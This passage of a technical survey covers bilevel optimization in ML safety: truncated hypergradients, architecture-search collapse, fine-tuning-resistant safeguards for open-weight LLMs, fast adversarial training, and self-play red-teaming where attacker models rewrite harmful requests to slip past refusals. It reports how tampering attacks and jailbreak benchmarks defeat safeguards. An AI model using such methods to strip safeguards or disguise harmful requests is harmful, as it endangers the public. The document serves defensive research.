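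A common compromise is to differentiate through a few inner steps. With a step size of 0.1, each inner step moves $y$ a tenth of the way to $x$, so $K$ steps from $y_0$ give $y_K = x + 0.9^K (y_0 - x)$. If $x$ rises while $y_0$ stays fixed, $y_K$ rises by only $1 - 0.9^K$ times as much. For $K = 5$ this factor is 0.41, and the outer player settles where $0.41(x-1) + 0.5x = 0$, at about $x = 0.45$.

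| Inner steps differentiated | Share of the response counted | Where $x$ settles | $F(x)$ there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.450 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.566 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.637 | 0.167 |
| Exact hypergradient | 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

In every row $y = x$ at the end, so a developer who measured the tracking error would find none.

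Without the term $\tfrac14 x^2$, every row except the first would reach the right answer, $x = 1$, because counting only part of the response would just rescale the gradient. The error appears when the outer objective trades off a direct penalty on $x$ against a benefit that depends on $x$ only through $y$. Safety regularizers have this form because they trade off a model's ordinary performance, which depends directly on its weights, against its behavior after someone else has trained it further.

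### Differentiating through only the last steps

Exact differentiation through a long inner run needs a lot of memory, because the standard method stores every intermediate $y$. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, storing the weights alone for 64 steps takes about a terabyte. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a lower-memory method that runs all the inner steps but differentiates through only the last $K$.

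They prove that if the inner loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ and the inner step size $\beta$ is small enough, the error in the outer gradient shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\beta\mu)^K$. In the example, the error for a long inner run is $0.9^K |y-1|$, the largest their bound allows. If the inner loss had a thousandth of the curvature, five steps would capture 0.05% of the response instead of 41%, and $x$ would settle near 0.001.

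Shaban and colleagues also show that if the outer loss does not depend directly on $x$, then under some further conditions even truncation to $K = 1$ leads to a point where the true gradient is zero. They prove that this can fail when the direct term interferes with the response term. In a two-parameter test, one-step truncation reached the right solution when the outer loss had no direct penalty on $x$. Adding that penalty made it converge to a worse point, and raising $K$ quickly reduced the error.

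Differentiating through fewer inner steps did little practical harm in the larger experiments. In one, the outer player weighted 5,000 handwritten digits, half of them mislabeled, and the inner player trained a linear classifier on them for 100 steps. Test accuracy was 87.5% when the outer player differentiated through one step, 88.1% with five and 88.3% with all 100. In another, the outer player learned starting weights and training settings for a network that had to recognize new handwritten characters from one example each.

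| Inner steps run | Inner steps differentiated | Outer updates | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per outer update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5,000 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 5,000 | 96.3 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 95.8 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 15,000 | 97.7 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 15,000 | 97.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 15,000 | 96.6 | 0.1 |

The outer loss in this task depends directly on $x$, so in theory the error could persist, but the truncated gradients still gave descent directions throughout training. In the last row, the inner run itself is shortened to one step, and accuracy is 1.1 points lower than with a 50-step run and the same one-step derivative. Shortening the run replaces the intended objective, whereas truncating the derivative approximates that objective's gradient.

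### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, isolated the effect of shortening the inner run. In their problem, $x$ is a schedule of learning rates, $y$ is the network trained with it, and the outer loss is the network's final loss. Tuning $x$ takes thousands of outer steps, so researchers usually simulate only a few hundred inner steps and hope the schedule also suits a much longer run. Wu and colleagues computed exact gradients and gave the outer player ample time to optimize, so that the short horizon would be the only likely cause of a bad result.

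A loss with one steep and one flat direction shows why the horizon matters. In this example, the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the current losses are 0.05 and 0.5, and the noise in each gradient has a variance equal to the curvature, as Wu and colleagues assume. The learning rate that minimizes the total loss one step ahead is about 0.1. A rate of 1 does much worse after one step, because noise raises the steep direction's loss to 0.5. But after 100 steps at a rate of 1 and 20 more at 0.1, the total loss is about 0.10, compared with 0.42 after 120 steps at 0.1. The high rate makes progress along the flat direction, and a short period at a low rate then removes most of the noise.

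In a version with 1,000 directions, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the learning rate and momentum over 250 steps. Choosing them to minimize the loss one step ahead gave a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed values gave 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 gave 4.25. Without noise, the one-step choice was as good as the schedule optimized for step 250.

They then tuned a two-parameter learning-rate schedule for a small network on handwritten digits, with horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. When they trained for 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned on the 100-step horizon gave a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned on the full horizon. Classification error differed less drastically, although the network with the 100-step schedule was clearly undertrained. Adjusting the learning rate during training, with a lookahead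 of five steps, also lowered the rate too quickly. When they removed the noise from the lookahead by reusing one batch of data, the learning rates became so high that training was unstable.

These failures would not matter in the character-recognition task, where a user trains for only a few steps. A short horizon is harmful when the later training is longer than the simulated training. The developer of a safeguard for published weights can't control how long the later training lasts, because the attacker chooses that.

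### Architecture search that collapses

The popular method differentiable architecture search (DARTS) takes only one inner step between outer updates. Each connection in its network initially computes a weighted mixture of candidate operations, such as a convolution or a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged). The outer player adjusts the mixture weights to lower the loss on validation data, and the inner player trains the network's weights on training data. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest mixture weights and retrains the resulting network from scratch.

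In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran the method on four simplified sets of candidate operations and three image datasets. On three of the sets, the search chose skip connections for most of the network. The fourth set included an operation that replaced its input with random noise, and on CIFAR-10 the search selected it for five of eight connections. In a smaller space of 81 architectures, all of which they had evaluated in advance, the search came close to the best one and then moved away after about 40 passes through the data. The search network's validation error did not worsen as this happened.

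Zela and colleagues reject the single inner step as the explanation for the bad architectures because the validation error converged. They found that bad architectures coincided with sharp curvature of the validation loss in the mixture weights, with a correlation of 0.87 between curvature and test error across 24 architectures. When the curvature is sharp, rounding the mixture to a few discrete operations can raise the loss a lot. Stopping the search after a rapid rise in curvature improved the average result in all 12 settings. A stronger weight penalty in the inner problem also helped. On CIFAR-10 with the noise operation available, running four searches with different penalties and keeping the best result gave a test error of 3.56%, compared with 7.20% for four ordinary searches.

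The convergence of the validation error is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error is a joint score for two players that trained together. Dataset distillation has shown that a joint score can be excellent when the outer solution is poor. The evidence from the stronger weight penalty is also inconclusive, because the penalty adds inner curvature, which also makes one inner step capture a larger share of the response.

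Other researchers dispute the role of curvature. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) found good architectures in searches where the curvature kept growing. In *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that skip connections have an unfair advantage during the search because they easily recover from a low weight and become dominant. Their method adds a separate skip connection to cancel this advantage. The collapse is therefore solid evidence that the outer loss recorded during joint training can be misleading, but the missing response term may not be the cause of the collapse.

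### Repairs and their costs

Implicit differentiation avoids the inner path altogether. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|y-x\|^2$ to the inner loss, which keeps the trained weights near their starting point $x$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the original inner loss at the solution, the response to a small change in $x$ is

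$$\frac{dy^*}{dx} = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} H\right)^{-1}.$$

How far the inner solution moves when $x$ changes depends only on where the inner run ends. In one dimension with $H = 9\lambda$, moving $x$ by 1 moves the solution by 0.1. First-order MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which needs less computation, treats the solution as always moving exactly as far as $x$. That would overstate the movement tenfold here.

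Rajeswaran and colleagues solve the corresponding linear system with the conjugate gradient method instead of forming the inverse matrix. The method needs only products of $H$ with vectors, and its memory use does not grow with the length of the inner run. Shaban and colleagues compare this with truncation. If the largest inner curvature is 100 times the smallest, reducing the error to 1% takes about 44 conjugate gradient steps or 460 differentiated inner steps, ignoring constants. This advantage depends on solving the inner problem accurately. The theory also requires $\lambda$ to be large enough to make the inner problem strongly convex. A large $\lambda$ suits meta-learning, where staying near $x$ prevents overfitting, but an attacker who fine-tunes a published model has no reason to stay near its original weights.

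Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, use evolution strategies instead of differentiation. These run many copies of the inner training with slightly different values of $x$ and estimate the gradient by comparing the copies' losses. If the copies restart from a common state after every short segment, the estimate misses how earlier values of $x$ affect later segments. The persistent version lets each copy continue and keeps a running total of the changes made to its $x$. Weighting each segment's loss by this total removes the truncation bias for a slightly smoothed version of the objective.

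On a one-parameter problem where short segments give a gradient with the wrong sign, persistent evolution strategies performed almost as well as an exact gradient. Truncated differentiation failed with segments of 1 and 10 steps and needed 100 to move in the right direction. The persistent method also found the right learning-rate schedule in a version of the digit problem from Wu and colleagues, using segments of 10 or 100 steps from a 5,000-step run. Ordinary evolution strategies with the same segments converged to a poor schedule.

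The method needs memory for many copies of the model, because fewer copies give noisier gradients. The one-parameter test used 1,000 copies, and the same number of copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 16 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The copies are also affected by old values of $x$, so the outer player must change $x$ slowly enough to keep these effects small.

By 2026, researchers had several ways to restore the response term without storing a whole inner run. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) describes a shift from expensive methods based on second derivatives to first-order and penalty-based ones. A penalty method lets both players minimize the outer loss plus $\rho$ times the inner player's remaining error. In the opening example, this means minimizing

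$$\tfrac12(y-1)^2 + \tfrac14 x^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(y-x)^2$$

over $x$ and $y$ together. The solution has $x = 0.645$ for $\rho = 10$ and $x = 0.664$ for $\rho = 100$, and it needs no second derivatives. But a large $\rho$ makes the joint problem steep in some directions, which limits the step size.

*BROS* (2026) adds a third variable, $z$, that tracks the solution of the linear system in the hypergradient while $x$ and $y$ are still changing. In the example, $z$ follows $y - 1$ and the outer player follows $x/2 + z$. All three variables then converge to the right solution, even with the same small learning rate. But $z$ can also lag, so its tracking error adds to that of $y$. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) instead uses a compact approximation of the curvature matrix.

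Differentiating through more inner steps can make gradient estimates worse. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) compares these estimates with exact gradients at 225 outer points, each with 100 inner starting points. The estimates agreed well with the exact gradients when there were few steps, but became several orders of magnitude too large as the number of steps grew. The calculation multiplies one matrix per inner step, so a factor of only 1.1 per step compounds to about 450 over 64 steps. Dropping the second derivatives made the estimates more stable.

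### Blocking a task in a small language model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, used meta-learning to make a model hard to adapt to a harmful task. From the weights $x$ that the developer will publish, a simulated attacker takes $K$ fine-tuning steps, which produce weights $y_1, \dots, y_K$. The developer minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{desired}}(x) - \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \ell_{\text{harmful}}(y_k),$$

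so the published model should do well at its intended task and badly at the harmful one, even after the attacker's training. Averaging over all $K$ steps matters, because a model that resisted only at step $K$ would be vulnerable to an attacker who stopped earlier. The attacker's learning rate and final layer also adapt during training to make the attack stronger.

A two-class classifier could exploit this objective by learning to give the wrong answer every time. Its loss would be high, but an attacker could simply reverse the answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore refitted the attacker's outputs with an optimal linear correction before measuring the harmful loss.

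The experiments tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The desired task was identifying a person's profession, and the task to block was identifying their gender. The developer trained the model for 50,000 outer steps. An attacker with a limited number of examples then tried 50 combinations of training settings, with up to 1,000 steps each.

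With 16 simulated steps, the method protected against much longer fine-tuning runs. The attacker did about as well as one who started from random weights, so pretraining no longer gave it an advantage. Without simulated steps, the method reduces to an older one that removes information about the harmful task from the model's internal representations. The older method had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model, so the protection depended on simulating the attacker's steps.

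The experiment was small and measured protection only against attackers with little data. The simulated and real attacks also used the same kind of data and task. Henderson and colleagues leave larger models, related datasets and stronger attackers to future work, and they warn against overconfidence in the method.

### Tamper-resistant safeguards

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first installs an ordinary safeguard and then minimizes

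$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(x))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(x).$$

Here $\text{attack}(x)$ is the model after simulated harmful fine-tuning, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard still works, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the original model keeps its ordinary abilities. Training to prevent the recovery of hazardous knowledge used simulated attacks of 64 steps and 750 outer steps. The loss covers many points along each simulated attack, so one 64-step run also simulates shorter attacks.

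To avoid differentiating through the attack, the method writes $\text{attack}(x)$ as $x$ plus a displacement and treats the displacement as a constant. The outer player computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights. Like first-order MAML, this straight-through approximation assumes that moving the starting weights moves the endpoint by the same amount.

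This approximation is correct in directions where the attacker's loss is flat. But in a direction with curvature $h$, each step of size $\beta$ shrinks a change in the starting point by a factor of $1 - \beta h$. If $\beta h = 0.1$, only $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%, of the change remains after 64 steps, so the approximation overstates its effect by a factor of more than 800. Plain gradients make the opposite error in the opening example, where they ignore the inner player's response entirely. A developer can lower $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to correct an overall exaggeration, but no single weight can correct directions that need different factors. The outer player may then sacrifice ordinary performance for changes that the attacker will undo. The simulated attack is still a real training run, so its endpoint gives a valid measurement of the safeguard against that attack.

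The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When the developer tried to raise the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success rewarding the model for high entropy after the attack, meaning predictions spread evenly over all possible words. With this loss, the safeguard eventually held throughout the simulated run.

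Hazardous knowledge was measured with multiple-choice questions on related expert topics, where guessing scores 25%. The results after fine-tuning are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default.

| Accuracy (%) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous topics, no safeguard | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Hazardous topics after attack, best earlier method | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
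| Hazardous topics after attack, TAR | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Other topics before attack, no safeguard | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Other topics before attack, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

Earlier safeguards lost most of their effect, while TAR kept accuracy close to guessing in two of the three areas. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a general-purpose model. In biosecurity, lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 recovered 7.8 of those points but raised the accuracy after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, as the biosecurity version gained 5 points on economics questions and only 2 on hazardous ones after training on economics texts.

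The results were weaker for a safeguard meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests. After five fine-tuning attacks, known methods of bypassing refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Protection beyond the simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues trained models with TAR using simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then ran a 1,000-step attack on each model. Within this range, longer simulated attacks kept the attacker's loss high for longer. The protection lasted well beyond 64 steps, which is impressive given how badly learned learning rates generalized from short horizons.

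Durability was less consistent at 1,000 steps than at 500. Across five runs of one attack, differing only in the order of the training data, the attacker's loss plateaued for the first 500 steps and then varied from run to run. The initial tests did not reveal this variation because a software fault overrode the random seeds, so the test attacks used only data orders that had already occurred in training.

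The choice of simulated attacks mattered too. An earlier version of TAR had failed against attacks that trained first on harmless data and then on hazardous data. Adding a 64-step version of this sequence to the inner loop lowered the attackers' accuracy after 500-step attacks of the same kind from 58.7% to 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This shows that a developer can repair a known weakness, but also how much the earlier safeguard depended on which attacks the inner loop contained. In the nested problem, the outer player had optimized against a smaller set of responses than the real attacker could choose from.

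Later evaluations, including *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), found that such safeguards were less durable under training conditions that the inner loop had not simulated. Results are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures. To make them comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of tests to 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

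SEAM, a 2025 safeguard, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker rather than just resist it. Its effect still depends on what the attacker does, so it still needs to be tested against unfamiliar training conditions.

Another option is to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does. It reports that the resulting models appear to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested, though the comparison is rough because those studies used different models, data and training settings. Filtering doesn't simulate an attack, so there is no inner run to shorten and no response term to approximate. However, the developer must know before pretraining which knowledge to exclude, and adding filtering to a finished model is expensive.

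Filtering does not guarantee protection either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point in its title. For example, in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with more than 90% accuracy from only ten examples when the biographies kept their original pronouns. The network had no prior knowledge to remove, but the task was easy enough to learn from the attacker's own data. Pretraining gave an attacker little advantage for a safeguard to remove until Henderson and colleagues replaced the pronouns with "they".

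## Adversarial training against weak or outdated attackers

The tamper-resistant safeguards were weakest against attacks missing from their inner loop. Even when the inner loop permits the right attacks, training may not find them, either because the search for each attack stops too soon or because the attacker is a trained model that learned to beat an older defender. Image classifiers show the effect of too little search separately from that of an outdated attacker, because each attack starts afresh against the current classifier. A language model attacker keeps its weights from round to round, so it can become outdated.

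### What a low adversarial loss guarantees

If the average worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues aim to minimize is close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation fools the classifier, however an attacker searches for one. But this guarantee applies to the true maximum, and training only measures the loss at the perturbation its own search found. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the true maximum is NP-hard, so training has to approximate it. They also note that every image has its own inner problem, so there is no single $y$ for alternating updates to improve from batch to batch.

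The usual approximation is Mądry and colleagues' multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. In their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few steps. Their trained networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR10 photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

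The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size instead:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_u L(x,u,\ell)\right).$$

If the loss is linear over the permitted range, the one-step attack finds the exact maximum, because each pixel raises the loss most at one of its limits. If the loss curves, one step can end at a much lower loss. Suppose an image has one pixel, which an attacker may brighten by up to 1 unit, and brightening it by $\delta$ gives a loss of $4\delta(1-\delta)$. The slope at zero is positive, so the one-step attack brightens the pixel by the full unit, where the loss is 0. The maximum is 1, at $\delta = 0.5$, and two steps of 0.25 reach it.

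A classifier trained on one-step attacks can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by distorting its loss surface so that the attack fails to find nearby inputs with high loss.

### Sudden collapse under one-step training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term catastrophic overfitting for a classifier's abrupt loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training against one-step attacks. They trained classifiers on CIFAR10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tested them using a 50-step attack with 10 random restarts.

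| Training attack | Accuracy under the test attack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| One step from a random start | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Seven steps | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Because random starts worked so well, Wong and colleagues argued that defenders do not need strong adversaries during training. Their best evidence comes from small digit classifiers, for which integer programming can determine exactly whether any permitted attack succeeds. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 96.8% of digits were provably safe after one-step training and 96.7% after multi-step training. These figures measure worst-case robustness, but on an easy dataset and at a third of the perturbation size used in training.

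Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a collapse during training. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the multi-step attack had never raised the average loss more than 5% above the one-step attack's level. The inner player had been close to its best response for most of the run, until the outer player moved to a region where one step of search no longer worked.

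"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" attributes the collapse of one-step training to a loss of local linearity. Its measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random permitted perturbation of it. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout the permitted range, so the one-step attack is close to optimal. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. It is high in a randomly initialized network, which explains why one-step training works at first.

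A network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in the same way. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deeper networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account also explains why random starts help. A random start followed by clipping makes the average perturbation smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Shrinking the one-step attack to 7/255, without a random start, worked about as well as using one (45.35% and 45.60%, both with early stopping). Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by exposing the classifier to more varied perturbations, but variety was not essential, since multi-step training still gave about 50%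 robust accuracy when Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every pixel's perturbation to one of its two limits.

### Remedies and the state of the problem in 2026

Random starts mostly delay the collapse rather than prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable $\varepsilon$ only from 6/255 to 9/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Early stopping preserves some robustness, but at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ it left one-step training with random starts at 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step training.

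Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed penalizing low gradient alignment, which prevented the collapse even at $\varepsilon = 32/255$ but made training about three times slower than plain one-step training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the images also prevents the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity. Training against a stronger attacker can also reverse the collapse after it happens. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the classifier recovered from each collapse after a few batches of multi-step training.

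Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed classifier has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the training attack as the trigger. *SORA* (2026) lists remedies that add randomness, regularize abnormal examples or adapt the attack's step size, and proposes another.

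*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. Robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. In a repeat run with more frequent checkpoints, it fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but robust accuracy dropped by about three quarters. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

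This is hard to reconcile with the run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, where accuracy under the training attack doubled and the collapse looked like a large gain for the outer player. Pan's use of label smoothing may explain some of the difference. Label smoothing gives the wrong classes some of the target probability, so the loss stays fairly high even when every image is classified correctly.

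The attack used to check for the collapse has to be much stronger than the training attack. Wong and colleagues used a five-step attack on a single batch. In Pan's run, robust accuracy measured with three small attack steps rose to 86% during the collapse, because training had made short attacks in general unreliable against the classifier.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack falls more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with a new training loss, it reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR10, about the same as multi-step training with averaged weights (50.49%). On CIFAR100, the new loss reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for multi-step training, with about half the computation. Without resets, two of four CIFAR10 runs collapsed.

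However, only one of the four protected runs triggered a reset. In that run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one pass through the data, and final robust accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and reports one collapse that the ten-step check missed. One-step training can now match multi-step training on small images, but developers still need strong attacks to know whether a particular run has worked.

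### One language model in both roles

Searching for a fresh attack at every training step is much harder with text. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some earlier methods took hours per attack. Developers can train an attacker model instead, but they usually train it against a fixed defender, then patch the defender and start again. The attacker's training is out of date once the defender has changed.

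Liu and colleagues train both sides continuously with a method called Self-RedTeam, in which one set of weights plays both roles. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent. The defender answers, and a separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender's main reward is

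$$R = \pm r_h \pm r_f,$$

where the first sign is positive if the answer is harmless, and the second is positive if the defender refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one. The attacker receives $-R$, so it can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal. Smaller rewards encourage both roles to follow the output format and the attacker to preserve the request's intent. Each role reasons privately before it writes.

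An attacker and defender that share weights can still become unevenly matched. A model that becomes more cautious as a defender may also become a worse attacker, and the drop in attack success would then look like better defense.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that the defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including any refusal. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender would earn −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium.

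The argument is valid and extends to approximate equilibria. If neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategy, and safe answers earn exactly 0, the probability of an unsafe answer to any prompt is at most $2\epsilon$. A developer who could bound $\epsilon$ would have a worst-case safety guarantee. The theorem does not show whether training gets close to an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

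Several of its assumptions are also stronger than they look:

- Under the implemented reward, refusing a harmless request earns $r_h - r_f$, and giving a harmful answer to a request judged harmless earns $r_f - r_h$. The theorem's premises therefore hold only if $r_h$ is larger than $r_f$. If they are equal, both outcomes earn 0.
- The proof treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models sample their answers. If safe, helpful answers can earn 1, an equilibrium defender could respond unsafely up to half the time to a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends.
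- "Safe" means safe according to the classifier, so the theorem does not cover the classifier's own mistakes.

Liu and colleagues treat the smaller rewards as constraints on the players and state that the theorem still applies. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that sends only one prompt, which may be harmful. The constraints exclude this defender because it refuses harmless requests, and they exclude the attacker if its only prompt is harmful. The proof would need a different comparison, such as a defender that refuses only harmful requests, which would have to be able to recognize them.

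### Training one side alone

To test whether both sides need to adapt, Liu and colleagues also trained each role separately. Against a fixed defender, the attacker kept succeeding, but its attacks narrowed to a few types. A language model sorted them into 35 categories and placed 86.3% in one, while no category held more than 30% of the self-play attacks. Self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. The fixed-defender attacker drifted from its instructions too, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept the original intent. The narrowing would be expected from a best response to a fixed target, because an attacker gains nothing from finding new weaknesses while an old one still works. Diversity is useful for training a defender, but it does not show that each attack is stronger.

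A defender trained alone on a fixed set of requests quickly became almost perfectly harmless on them. It did less well on unfamiliar attacks, as these results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model show. WildJailbreak, HarmBench and DAN are collections of prewritten attacks, and the last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding (%) | HarmBench attacks succeeding (%) | DAN attacks succeeding (%) | Conversation win rate (%) |
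|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, plus conversation data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus conversation data | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 38.1 |

Self-play gave a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, but the conversation data that restored the model's general quality reduced that advantage and removed the one on DAN. The comparison also doesn't show why self-play helped, because the defender-only runs used the original requests while the self-play attacker rewrote half of them. Self-play may have helped because its attacker adapted, or simply because the defender trained on disguised requests. Separating these explanations requires a run with an attacker that rewrites requests but does not improve.

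### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) include such a run in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time. They object to shared weights because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe, and because the two objectives can interfere. For example, the attacker may learn to refuse its task.

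AdvGame also avoids a zero-sum reward. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal. In AdvGame, the attacker instead gets a higher reward when the defender treats a request as the opposite kind, by complying with a harmful request or deflecting a harmless one.

A judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at comparing than at scoring. Both players generate their training data with a running average of their recent weights. In this report's terms, the updates are simultaneous and use slightly outdated versions of both players.

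The following results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The third row uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses numerical scores, and the last three rows each change one part of AdvGame.

| Attacks succeeding (%) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
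| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training against an attacker that had learned only the output format achieved 82% to 99% of AdvGame's total reduction in attack success, depending on the benchmark. Letting the attacker improve roughly halved the remaining successes on WildJailbreak, but the choice of judge and the use of averaged weights mattered more. This suggests that much of Self-RedTeam's advantage over defender-only training could also have come from training on rewritten requests.

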